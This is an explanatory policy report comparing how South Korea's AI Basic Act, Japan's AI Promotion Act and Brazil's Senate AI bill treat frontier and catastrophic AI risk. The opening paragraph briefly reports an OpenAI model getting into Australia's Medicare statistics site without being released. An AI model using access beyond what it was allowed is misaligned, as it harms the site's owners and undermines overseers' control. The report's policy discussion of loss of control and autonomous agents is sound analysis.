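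The act's obligations are still limited in two ways. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, much as the Parliament's 2023 text did. A developer planning a release has to consider risks from the development stage, but one that keeps its strongest model for internal use may have far fewer obligations to the Commission, even if that model can do damage without being released, as the OpenAI model did when it got into Australia's Medicare statistics site.

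## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its safety duty for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Most of it promotes the AI industry, but Article 32 places a safety duty on companies whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. Press accounts of the two main committee sessions, however, do not mention anyone discussing extinction, loss of control or AGI. Bengio and Harris had both asked for a compute-based rule in Canada, but the bill there died.

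### Nineteen bills and two committee sessions

An earlier AI bill lapsed when the previous National Assembly's term ended in 2024. Members of the new Assembly introduced many competing proposals, and the science committee merged 19 of them. According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024), in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*, five came from the ruling People Power Party, twelve came from the opposition and two had sponsors from both sides.

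Ten of these bills were pending when the science committee held a public hearing in September 2024. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) describes broad agreement that the country needed a law. The People Power Party prioritized promoting the industry, while the opposition Democratic Party prioritized regulating safety.

Among the experts, Bae Kyung-hoon, head of LG's AI research institute, wanted a minimal set of standards that legislators could refine later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said the law should contain only basic principles, with separate rules for each sector. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, wanted effective enforcement.

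The newspaper mentions only one misuse of AI, deepfakes, which civic groups feared legislators would neglect if they concentrated on growth. So "safety" was one side of the main argument that day, but the word seems to have meant the safety of products already on sale.

The judiciary committee, which checks bills before the full Assembly votes, took up the merged text on 17 December, two weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that members wanted to pass it promptly but disagreed over several clauses. Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, objected that the bill exempted AI for defence and national security and let the government define the exemption by decree. He said somebody had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "recent insurrection" and asked whether the exemption would allow AI to be used that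 way. He also suggested treating defence AI as high-impact, the Korean term for high-risk. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that defence could have its own law later.

Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party disliked the ministry's new power to investigate companies. An official from the culture ministry wanted developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data, for the sake of copyright holders. Kim Hyun, another Democrat, called that unacceptable, and Yoo said the acting president had settled the question that morning.

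Kim Yong-min was worried that the defence exemption would allow surveillance of politicians. The exemption was still the closest the discussion came to catastrophic risk, since a military could misuse a very capable model on a large scale.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the day of the final vote didn't highlight the largest models either. Its summary had three headings: the bodies that would run AI policy, support for the industry, and trust in high-impact and generative AI.

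A witness may have mentioned rogue AI in passing without newspapers reporting it. But reporters covered a dispute over investigation powers, so they are less likely to have ignored a sustained argument about human extinction. On this evidence, Article 32 reached "enacted", the last step of uptake, without any recorded debate on the danger that usually justifies such a rule.

### Where Article 32 came from

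Four civil-society groups compared 11 of the bills clause by clause in a joint opinion of 31 October 2024, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*. Two of the bills contained a provision similar to Article 32.

Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party had proposed a duty to ensure the safety of generative AI. Kim Woo-young, a Democrat, had proposed one for companies behind "high-risk general-purpose foundation models". Kim's proposal would have required those companies to report information about their training data, the results of safety evaluations and their cybersecurity measures.

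The groups thought both proposals were too narrow. They pointed out that "generative" describes what a system produces, while the underlying model may also make predictions or decisions. They preferred the term "general-purpose AI" and asked for a safety duty on such systems above a certain threshold, where the danger to society was large. They cited the EU's AI Act and the American executive order as precedents.

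Article 32 has a safety duty like Jeong's, a report to the government like Kim Woo-young's, and a threshold like the one the groups wanted. The groups' comparison mentions no compute trigger in either bill, so the trigger probably came from somewhere else. It could have come from a later bill, since eight of the 19 merged bills were not among the 11 that the groups compared. It could also have come from the ministry or from the committee, which added material of its own when it merged the texts, as Park complained about the investigation clause.

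The foreign influence is easier to see in the threshold the government later chose, 10^26 operations, which matches the one in President Biden's order and is ten times the EU's. South Korea had also signed the Bletchley Declaration and hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, so officials had discussed frontier risks with other governments before the committee met and didn't need a witness to suggest a frontier rule.

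Cho In-cheol, a Democrat, dealt with control more directly in another bill, which proposed an emergency stop for AI products. The civil-society groups supported this and thought it should be mandatory for high-risk AI. They were probably thinking of ordinary machines, because elsewhere in their opinion they described an industrial robot that mistook a worker for a box and crushed him. Shin & Kim's summary of the final Act's duties includes human oversight of high-impact systems but no emergency stop.

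### The duties step by step

A company whose system falls under Article 32 has to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks at each stage of the system's life
2. set up arrangements for monitoring the system and managing its risks
3. submit the results to the science minister.

Foreign companies above a certain size must also appoint an agent in South Korea, who submits these results for them. This requirement matters more for Article 32 than for most of the Act, because the largest models come from abroad.

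As Shin & Kim describe it, the article doesn't list particular risks. A developer could write a thorough report on bias and inaccuracy and say little about weapons or loss of control, unless the ministry's detailed rules required more. The EU's code of practice avoids this problem by naming four risks that developers must always assess.

The ministry can investigate if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint, and can then order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000. The Act provides no fine for breaching Article 32 itself, so a developer that skips the risk assessment can avoid a fine by complying once it is ordered to.

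By contrast, a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI can be fined without a prior order. The maximum fine is the same, about 0.05% of Harris's lowest estimate of the cost of GPT-4's computing power. A developer with a large business in South Korea might still take seriously an order to stop.

| | South Korea, Article 32 | EU, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
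| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, considered with other conditions | 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor, report results | Evaluate, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| In force | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines available | January 2027 at the earliest | 2 August 2026 |
| Largest fine | 30 million won, for ignoring an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

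### A threshold that no model met

Legislators left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the ministry published in draft on 8 September 2025. The draft used the figure from Biden's order, which President Trump had already revoked.

Under the decree, a "high-performance" model is one trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to ZDNet Korea's *"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026). But passing that number isn't enough. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told reporters on 20 January 2026 that officials would also consider other conditions, including the level of the technology. He said no AI "in Korea or abroad" met the standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

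Kim's statement is plausible for Korean models but more surprising for foreign ones. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had reached 38% of the Korean figure in 2024, so it would be odd if no model anywhere had reached the full figure by January 2026. But Kim was talking about the whole test, so a foreign model could have passed 10^26 and still failed another condition.

Article 32 took effect on 22 January but applied to no existing models, so Korean companies did not yet have to pay to comply with it. Kim defended it as a precaution against much more powerful systems in future. That is a reasonable purpose for a law, and it is close to Harris's advice to Canadian MPs to write rules for future models.

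Industry representatives complained about the threshold. One told ZDNet Korea that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations isn't necessarily dangerous to society. Another said companies might lose the will to develop such models if the government didn't give clear criteria for judging danger. The ministry replied that compute was one tool for anticipating risks and not an absolute standard, but it offered no alternative.

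The two complaints conflict. A rule based on compute alone would be clear but sometimes wrong about which models are dangerous. The ministry added conditions that need an official's judgement, which made the test less likely to cover harmless models but harder for companies to predict.

### The rest of the decree

The decree has had more practical effect on generated text, images and video. The ministry first planned to accept markings that only machines could read. After objections that people wouldn't recognise deepfakes, it required companies to give at least one notice that a person can see or hear. Hidden watermarks are still acceptable for ordinary material that leaves a service, but realistic deepfakes need a visible or audible label. People who only use an AI service have no such duty.

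The Act defines high-impact AI by its use. The list translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. Companies must check for themselves whether their systems qualify and can ask the ministry if they are unsure.

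At the January briefing, Kim Kyung-man said the "high-impact AI" category covered only systems that worked without human involvement, and gave self-driving vehicles that need no driver in at least some conditions as a likely example. Under this interpretation, software that recommends job applicants would fall outside the category if a person made the final decision. But the lawyer Lee Keun-woo warned in a column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), that a manager who simply copies the software's ranking might not count as a meaningful check.

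### First in the world, or second

The EU's duties for systemic-risk models began to apply in August 2025, almost six months before Article 32 of South Korea's Act took effect. ZDNet Korea was therefore wrong, for frontier models, to call the Act the world's first of its kind. It acknowledged that the EU had legislated earlier, but reasoned that the EU's core duties would not apply until August 2026. The Commission still couldn't enforce the systemic-risk duties in January 2026, but South Korea had suspended its own fines too.

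Korean specialists were generally more modest. Shin & Kim and Yang Seung-yeop both ranked the country second after the EU. Yang's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) described the law as a mixture of Europe's emphasis on rights and America's on industry, leaning somewhat towards industry. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, makes the narrower and more defensible claim that South Korea was the first country to combine a national AI strategy, industrial support and regulation in one statute.

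### ITIF's case against the compute trigger

ITIF liked the strategy and most of the industrial policy but called the Act's regulatory mandates "blunt". It wanted the Assembly to remove compute from Article 32 because the amount used in training doesn't reliably predict risk. Instead, it proposed that South Korea's AI safety institute test systems after release in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings, so that regulators could respond to how AI performed in practice.

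This approach would probably work well for a medical system that misreads scans, because its errors would show up in use and officials could order a correction. It would work much less well for the dangers that compute thresholds are meant to catch. A model that helps someone build a weapon may do irreversible harm before the institute has tested it, and testing by sector could miss a general chatbot.

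The government could also keep the threshold as a first filter, as the EU does, and have the institute check how models behave after release. ITIF's objection is a good reason not to treat the threshold as a final judgment of a model's risk, but the ministry says it doesn't use it that way.

ITIF did get one of its smaller requests, a grace period before fines. Companies had also asked the Assembly for one. Park Seong-ho of the Korea Internet Corporations Association was among those who objected to the rules at a science committee hearing in February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Industry wanted a grace period of two or three years, and the ministry settled on at least one.

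### The case that the Act is too weak

The civil-society groups, by contrast, said nearly all the bills were vague about what companies had to do and had no penalty for failing to do it. Only Kwon Chil-seung's bill provided for banning some kinds of AI, and it left the government to decide which ones. The groups feared that companies would resist a ban once they had developed a harmful system.

They also objected to the science ministry as regulator because they thought it was too committed to promoting the industry. Canada's Centre for Digital Rights had made much the same complaint about that country's industry department.

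According to the groups, the ministry replied that regulation should be minimal because AI was at an early stage, and that penalties needed social consensus. The groups thought the second reply had no substance and asked whether the Act's other provisions didn't need consensus too. As evidence that AI was already doing harm, they cited, among other examples, KB Kookmin Bank, which they said had dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service. They did not use extinction or AGI as arguments, even when they asked for rules on the most powerful models.

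The final Act matches some of what the groups asked for. They had complained that the bills overlooked AI used to evaluate people in education, and the Act's high-impact list includes school assessments. They had also wanted protection for people who are affected by a decision but never use the AI themselves, and the Act defines an "affected person" separately from a user. Eight other bills also fed into the final text, so the groups may not have caused these changes. The Act has none of the prohibitions they wanted, and its fines are small.

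After the Act passed, the ministry defended it mainly against the criticism that it was too strict. Kim Kyung-man said more than 80% of its provisions were about promotion. He also conceded that it was incomplete, and compared it to a vehicle that sets off with its doors still open. He said the government would drive slowly and fix what was missing.

### The first year in force

Under the grace period, the ministry will not, in principle, investigate or fine companies until at least January 2027. Companies must still meet their duties under the act, as Lee reminded them in his column. The suspension of penalties includes the safety duty for the largest models, which, according to the ministry, covered no existing model when it came into force.

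By late September 2026, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, which includes labelling (Cho Byeo-ri, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026). Only about ten companies had asked for a ruling on whether their AI was high-impact, and officials were rewriting the guidelines on that category for publication by mid-2027 (Seoul Shinmun, *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"*, 2026).

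Bae, the LG researcher who had asked the committee for minimal standards in 2024, was by then science minister and a deputy prime minister. When people in the industry and elsewhere called for slower AI development, he told reporters that South Korea was in no position to slow down. He preferred to talk about taking responsibility for the speed of development.

The Assembly first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes changes to the national AI committee, support for specialists and encouragement for public bodies to use AI. Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026) reports that members introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One from Kim Hyun would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. In November, Kim Dong-won's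 *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reported criticism that the Act lacked procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident.

On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party proposed the amendment closest to frontier safety. It would let the government designate and manage "high-risk AI models" that might seriously threaten national security or public safety. According to Ahn's summary, Kim justified the amendment by saying that powerful new models had made such threats real and that the existing law had no adequate system for managing them. The summary doesn't mention Article 32.

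In 2024 Kim Sung-won sponsored one of the 19 original bills, which included a clause to permit AI first and regulate it afterwards. Civil-society groups had already got such a clause removed from the bill in the previous Assembly.

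## Japan's AI Promotion Act in the Diet

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the country's first general AI law on 28 May 2025. The AI Promotion Act creates a headquarters led by the prime minister, requires businesses to cooperate with the government, and contains no penalties. It doesn't mention AGI, frontier models or loss of control, and neither do the requests that committees in both houses attached to it. But both committees asked for research on AI alignment and for the government to consider regulation if existing laws couldn't handle new risks.

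### How a bill moves through the Diet

The cabinet approves a government bill and usually submits it first to the House of Representatives, the more powerful of the two chambers. The ruling parties have normally examined the text by then. A committee questions the responsible minister, can amend the bill, and votes on it before the full house does. The House of Councillors then repeats the process.

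Invited experts can ask a committee for amendments, as they did in Canada, but have little chance of getting them if the ruling parties have already settled the text. It is easier for a member to take up an expert's point and press the minister for an assurance on the record, or for members to put it in a supplementary resolution, a list of requests that the committee adopts alongside the bill. The resolution isn't binding, but ministers customarily promise to respect it, and members can remind them of it later.

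Opposition members had more leverage than usual in 2025 because the governing coalition had lost its majority in the House of Representatives in October 2024.

### Choices made before the bill arrived

The bill's basic approach was settled outside the Diet. Shinnosuke Fukuoka (2025), a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, gives the timeline in *AI新法を読み解く*. The government set up an AI Strategy Council in May 2023 and a study group on AI rules in August 2024. The study group published a draft report on 26 December, took public comments until 23 January, and submitted its interim report on 4 February 2025. The bill reached the Diet 24 days later, on 28 February. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, later told the council that the government had drawn on the report, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

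The study group's members therefore probably had the best chance of any experts to change the law. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor, as chair. His deputy was Akiko Murakami, who runs Japan's AI Safety Institute. Other members came from the main business federation, the software industry, law firms and a consumer advice association. Murakami's position gave officials a source of advice on advanced models before any committee met, though the list doesn't show what she advised.

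In the subtitle of its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for Japan to become the world's most "AI-friendly" country. Officials adopted much the same slogan for the Act. The white paper also has a chapter on safety, with headings on governance, disinformation, further work on AI safety, and copyright.

### What the Act does

The English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) has 28 articles in four chapters, the same number as the bill Fukuoka described when it was submitted. The system works like this:

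1. The prime minister chairs an AI strategy headquarters made up of all the cabinet ministers. It can ask ministries, local governments and, where particularly necessary, anybody else for help.
2. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopts. The Diet doesn't vote on it.
3. The government issues guidelines that follow international norms.
4. It collects information on how people are developing and using AI, and analyses cases in which misuse or bad methods have infringed people's rights. It can then give guidance and advice.

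Businesses "must cooperate" with these measures. Under the same article, they should also try to use AI actively. The Act sets no fines for ignoring the guidance and gives the government no power to order a product off the market.

Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025. The parts on the headquarters and the basic plan followed on 1 September, according to Cabinet Office slides from November 2025.

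### Where frontier risk could fit

The Act defines AI broadly and has no separate category for the most capable models. It also has no safety duty triggered by training compute, unlike the law South Korea passed five months earlier. Its list of dangers covers crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and "other issues harming citizens' peaceful daily lives". Officials could address a pandemic or a loss of control under that last phrase, since either would certainly harm daily life, but nothing in the list would prompt them to.

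Suppose the AI Safety Institute found that an American model gave a novice useful help with a pathogen. The government could investigate, advise the developer to strengthen its safeguards and warn the public. The developer would have a duty to cooperate, but if it refused, the Act would allow only more advice and publicity. The Act also does not require foreign developers to appoint a contact person in Japan.

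The Act applies to a business as soon as it intends to develop an AI product, and officials can also advise research institutes. It therefore covers models that a company trains and keeps on its own servers, which two stricter proposals, the European Parliament's 2023 text and Canada's proposed amendments, did not fully cover. Japan's government can ask about such a model, but the company may decide how much to disclose.

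The case analysis in the fourth step is less suited to catastrophic risks because it starts from infringements that have already happened. Officials would have to rely on their general power to follow research trends if they wanted to act on a dangerous test result before anybody was hurt.

### What the two committees asked for

The House of Representatives' cabinet committee attached 15 requests to the bill on 24 April 2025. The House of Councillors' cabinet committee attached 20 on 27 May, the day before the bill became law. Many of the requests are identical, but where the lists differ, the second is mostly more demanding.

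| Subject | House of Representatives committee | House of Councillors committee |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Promote research on AI that follows human ethics, values and purposes | Same |
| Companies that ignore guidance | Consider effective measures where serious risks may arise | Consider effective measures, for overseas companies too, without the "serious risk" condition |
| Accidents | No specific request | Build a system to detect accidents, or the possibility of one, quickly |
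| New risks that existing rules can't handle | Consider regulation in proportion to the risk | Same |
| Sexual deepfakes | Enforce the law strictly, protect victims, press sites to remove material | Same, and make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints |
| Jobs | No specific request | Study the effects, support retraining, avoid careless staff cuts in public services |

The request on alignment comes first in both lists. It is the closest either committee came to asking for action on loss of control, since an AI that reliably follows human purposes would not try to escape its overseers. But the members listed it alongside a principle on human dignity and gave no deadline, budget or responsible agency. A ministry could satisfy the request by funding work on making chatbots more polite, without addressing loss of control.

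The request on new risks would matter more if the government acted on it. Members wanted ministers to keep up with the latest knowledge and to consider regulation once a risk had become apparent. Whether this would help with catastrophic risk depends on what "apparent" means. The government could act in time if a laboratory test is enough evidence, but waiting for an incident might be too late because the first one might be catastrophic.

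Both committees were more specific about sexual deepfakes, particularly those made from pictures of children. They named steps that police and officials could take under existing law, and asked the government to work out how to make those steps more effective and to act on its findings. Sexual deepfakes already had victims, and members could see what would help them.

Neither list mentions AGI, superintelligence, advanced models or weapons. The second committee's list includes the sunlight that data centres block and the heat they give off, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. However, a resolution contains only what enough members will accept, so a witness or a single member could have raised any of these subjects in committee without it appearing in the resolution. Alignment research reached "recommended" on the scale of uptake, but the resolutions cannot show how far the warnings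 about catastrophe got.

### The argument over a light law

According to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, the government said it was legislating because Japan lagged behind in AI and many of its citizens were worried about the technology. Ministers intended the Act to work alongside the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which already included penalties.

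The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill gives figures for both reasons. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked twelfth, and $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of Japanese people had used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans and 56% of people in China. In a separate survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of the four countries shown, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, the highest share.

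Japan also has an unusually strong reason to want automation. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 put the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about 15 million people over 30 years, or roughly a fifth. The officials cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save the labour of about 12 million workers.

These figures support a law that promotes AI, but they are weaker evidence against penalties. Japan had no general AI law when it fell behind, so heavy regulation can't have caused the gap, though a strict new law might have widened it. The survey on trust raises a doubt about the government's choice, because people who want AI regulated may not find a duty to cooperate very reassuring, and Greg Sadler had argued in Australia that public distrust holds back adoption.

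The committees' requests contain much of the case for a stronger law. Members in both houses asked about "effective measures" because they saw that a company might ignore advice. They also noted that most generative AI services in Japan came from abroad. Voluntary guidance is less dependable with foreign developers, who have fewer reasons to care about the government's goodwill. They are also harder to compel, because they could withhold their products, as Yoshua Bengio warned Canadian senators.

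Relying on existing criminal law has a more basic weakness for frontier risk. A prosecutor needs an offender and usually a completed or attempted crime. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake can be prosecuted on that basis, but if an AI system does serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal, there may be nobody who intended the harm. The government defended a light law by citing innovation and everyday misuse, and did not address this problem.

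### The basic plan and the AI Safety Institute

Loss of control did come up after the Act passed, at the first meeting of the government's strategy headquarters, a 20-minute session on 12 September 2025. According to the minutes, the internal affairs minister, Seiichiro Murakami, mentioned concerns about military use abroad and about people becoming unable to control AI. He was reporting other people's worries and gave no date or probability. He wanted the government to study foreign strategies and gather specialists before writing the basic plan.

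The expert panel that both Diet committees had requested met a week later. The committees had asked for a varied membership, but at least ten of the 16 members on the panel's attendance list, including Akiko Murakami of the AI Safety Institute, had also attended the February meeting on the interim report.

The cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. The draft of its successor, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), states that the first plan aimed to use "trustworthy AI" to counter population decline, low investment and stagnant wages, and to identify risks promptly. The government had also strengthened the AI Safety Institute, which carries out technical evaluations of models.

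Officials sounded noticeably more worried in the draft of 19 June 2026. They wrote that the situation had changed significantly in six months, mainly because of AI agents. They were concerned about large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and about agents that find weaknesses in software, plan an attack and carry it out by themselves. They also promised to respond to criminals and terrorists who use AI, including for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, but their only example of a response was better handling of cyber incidents.

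AGI and loss of control are still missing from the draft's section on governance. Elsewhere, the officials noted that "AI creating AI" had become possible and counted it as one of the technology's advances. Bengio had warned Canadian senators about the same development three months earlier.

The AI Safety Institute would get much more to do. The Cabinet Office wanted it to:

- test "high-performance AI" proactively for threats to national security
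- collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents
- write safety guidelines that cover agents
- hire more technical specialists and build better facilities for testing
- pass its results to ministries so that they could change their rules.

The last of these matters because the Act never mentions the institute. A test result currently has no legal consequence for a developer, and the draft doesn't propose one. The institute would also need developers' permission to examine an unreleased model. It can warn ministers about a danger much more easily than it can prevent a release.

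Outsiders had little time to comment on any of this. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* that the consultation had lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month. It said the government had handled earlier AI guidelines similarly. These companies wanted more say over adoption, but a safety researcher commenting on testing would have faced the same deadline.

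The draft also committed the government to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act in response to high-performance AI. Ministers can expand the institute and rewrite the plan by cabinet decision, so they can change most of Japan's policy on advanced models without going back to the Diet. Compulsory testing or a power to block a release would need a new bill.

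## Brazil's Senate bill on AI, PL 2338/2023

Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, 16 days before South Korea's National Assembly passed its own AI law. The bill would ban some uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, and put duties on other uses. Catastrophic risk was not a main subject of the Senate's hearings or of the bargaining before the vote. In November 2026 the bill was still in committee in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

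### From a jurists' report to a Senate vote

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft the bill. The commission organised its hearings into 12 panels, according to a Senate record, and delivered its report in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Pacheco introduced the resulting bill in May 2023.

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine this bill and several others. Carlos Viana chaired it, Marcos Pontes was vice-chair, and Eduardo Gomes, as rapporteur, wrote its drafts. The committee had 120 days but took nearly 16 months, as the official history in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows.

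| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Eduardo Gomes presents a preliminary text for comment |
| 7 June 2024 | He files his first full report |
| 18 June 2024 | He files a second, and the committee approves more hearings |
| 4 July 2024 | He reads out a third version |
| 9 July 2024 | The committee postpones its vote |
| 28 November 2024 | He presents a new version |
| 3 December 2024 | He revises it again, and the committee postpones its vote by two days |
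| 5 December 2024 | The committee approves the bill |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves it |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends it to the Chamber |

Senators had proposed six amendments by the time the rapporteur filed his June report, and 198 by 3 December. He accepted 27 in full and more than 50 in part.

Business groups had been asking for more time since 2023. In the open letter *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta* (Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, 2023), technology associations objected that the bill was moving too fast and noted that it came from a report delivered in December 2022. They wanted legislators to take account of advances in the technology. In Canada, by contrast, Jérémie Harris had cited technical progress as a reason to act quickly.

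Another 24 business bodies urged caution in Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024). The forum's executive secretary, Rony Vainzof, had already appeared before the jurists' commission and the CTIA on behalf of two business federations.

In July 2024 Viana decided that the committee should wait until after the October municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). Pontes thought the delay was healthy. He told the outlet that it was silly to rush and that waiting wouldn't put the population at risk, because large companies already had compliance departments.

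Five months earlier, Yoshua Bengio had urged Canadian MPs not to wait. Pontes's answer works reasonably well for known problems that companies have rules for. It is less reassuring about abilities that developers discover only after training a model, because a compliance department can't check for a danger nobody has identified.

The full Senate approved the bill in a symbolic vote, without recording how each senator voted. Its record lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as opposed, although Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) later called the approval unanimous.

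### What "excessive risk" means

Under the Senate's text, companies that develop or supply an AI system would assess its risk themselves before putting it on the market. According to slides from the Chamber of Deputies (Câmara dos Deputados), the law would prohibit systems of "excessive risk" and put extra duties on "high-risk" ones.

The high-risk examples include self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, recruitment and systems that control access to essential services. Brasil de Fato (2024) also lists water and electricity supply, university entrance exams and criminal investigation. Companies would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system might affect people, and take measures against problems such as discriminatory bias.

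The banned uses are more varied. According to Brasil de Fato and the longer list in El Venezolano News, they include:

- using subliminal techniques to influence people's behaviour
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of people or groups to induce harmful behaviour
- government scoring of citizens, based on their social behaviour or personality, to decide who gets services
- predicting from people's traits or past conduct whether they will commit crimes
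- producing or spreading child sexual abuse material
- autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention
- real-time facial recognition in public places, except in specified situations.

"Excessive" therefore means that a use is unacceptable, however many people it harms. The term covers a single image of child abuse, and it also covers a government violating the rights of millions by scoring them, although that would not cause mass death. A chatbot that helped a novice make a pathogen could cause mass death, but it isn't one of the listed uses.

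Autonomous weapons are the item on the list closest to the dangers that witnesses described in Canberra and Ottawa. Large numbers of them could kill on a very large scale. But a weapon that chooses its own targets may be doing what its owner wants, so the problem is mainly deliberate harm, whereas loss of control could happen with software that was never meant as a weapon.

The ban also has a large gap, since the law would not apply to national defence, according to the Chamber's slides. On a plain reading, Brazil's armed forces could develop the weapons the bill prohibits, and the ban would mostly affect police, private companies and criminals. South Korea's act exempts defence too, but Brazil's exemption removes the most likely users from the one ban that deals directly with killing.

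The bill also exempts research and testing before launch, which leaves a gap in its coverage of unreleased models similar to those in the European Parliament's 2023 text and Canada's proposed amendments.

### General-purpose and generative systems

The jurists finished their report too early to learn much from ChatGPT, but the senators had two years to do so. The text they approved has separate rules for general-purpose and generative systems. Developers would have to consider possible systemic risk when assessing these systems before release. If they found such a risk, they would also have to document how they had tested for foreseeable dangers and which dangers remained.

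The Brazilian bill defines "systemic risk" differently from the EU's act, as potential harm from a general-purpose or generative system that would significantly affect individual and social rights. This would include both an engineered pandemic, which would violate the rights to life and health, and discrimination against Black Brazilians by a widely used chatbot. A developer could concentrate on discrimination and give little thought to pandemics, unless the regulator's detailed rules required otherwise.

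The copyright provisions are much more specific. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay the rights holders, who could negotiate individually or collectively. Rights holders could also forbid the use of their work, except for some non-commercial research by bodies such as universities and libraries. The bill would therefore give rights holders a clearer claim against AI companies than it would give people worried about a model's dangerous abilities.

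### What the hearings were about

The CTIA held 14 public hearings between 17 October 2023 and 4 September 2024. Their subjects, guests and the words used in them suggest that catastrophic risk was at most a marginal topic.

According to the Senate's record of the nine hearings from 25 October 2023 onwards, senators first wanted to discuss competitiveness, education and the labour market, then the principles of regulation, elections and disinformation, cybercrime, and the use of AI in sectors such as farming and banking. In 2024 they turned to the bill's risk classes, the duties on high-risk systems and self-regulation. None of the stated purposes mentions AGI, extinction or loss of control. The hearing on industry, farming, finance and the courts took place on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit, in which Brazil's government took part.

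On 1 July 2024 the committee held a hearing on what should count as excessive or high risk, an obvious opportunity to propose a class for the most dangerous models. Most of the witnesses spoke for business, including the software association ABES, the national industry confederation (CNI) and an AI trade association. The witnesses recorded across the nine hearings included judges, law professors, journalists, a union lawyer, Google's local policy manager and an official from the European Commission, but nobody from a group devoted to catastrophic risk like those that testified in Australia and Canada.

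A study of the transcripts offers a different kind of check. Gomes (2026), in *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil*, a master's dissertation by a researcher who shares the rapporteur's surname, put the text of all 14 hearings through software that sorts passages by the words they have in common. It found five groups:

| Group of passages | Share of the text |
|---|---|
| Innovation and Brazil's place in the world | 35.5% |
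| Governance and risk | 33.1% |
| Courtesies and the conduct of meetings | 22.5% |
| Informal explanation | 6.6% |
| Official formalities | 2.3% |

A third of the text was about governance and risk, but people were mostly discussing "high risk" as a legal category and how to regulate it. The words most typical of that third include "systems", "high", "risk", "transparency" and the abbreviation for an article of the bill.

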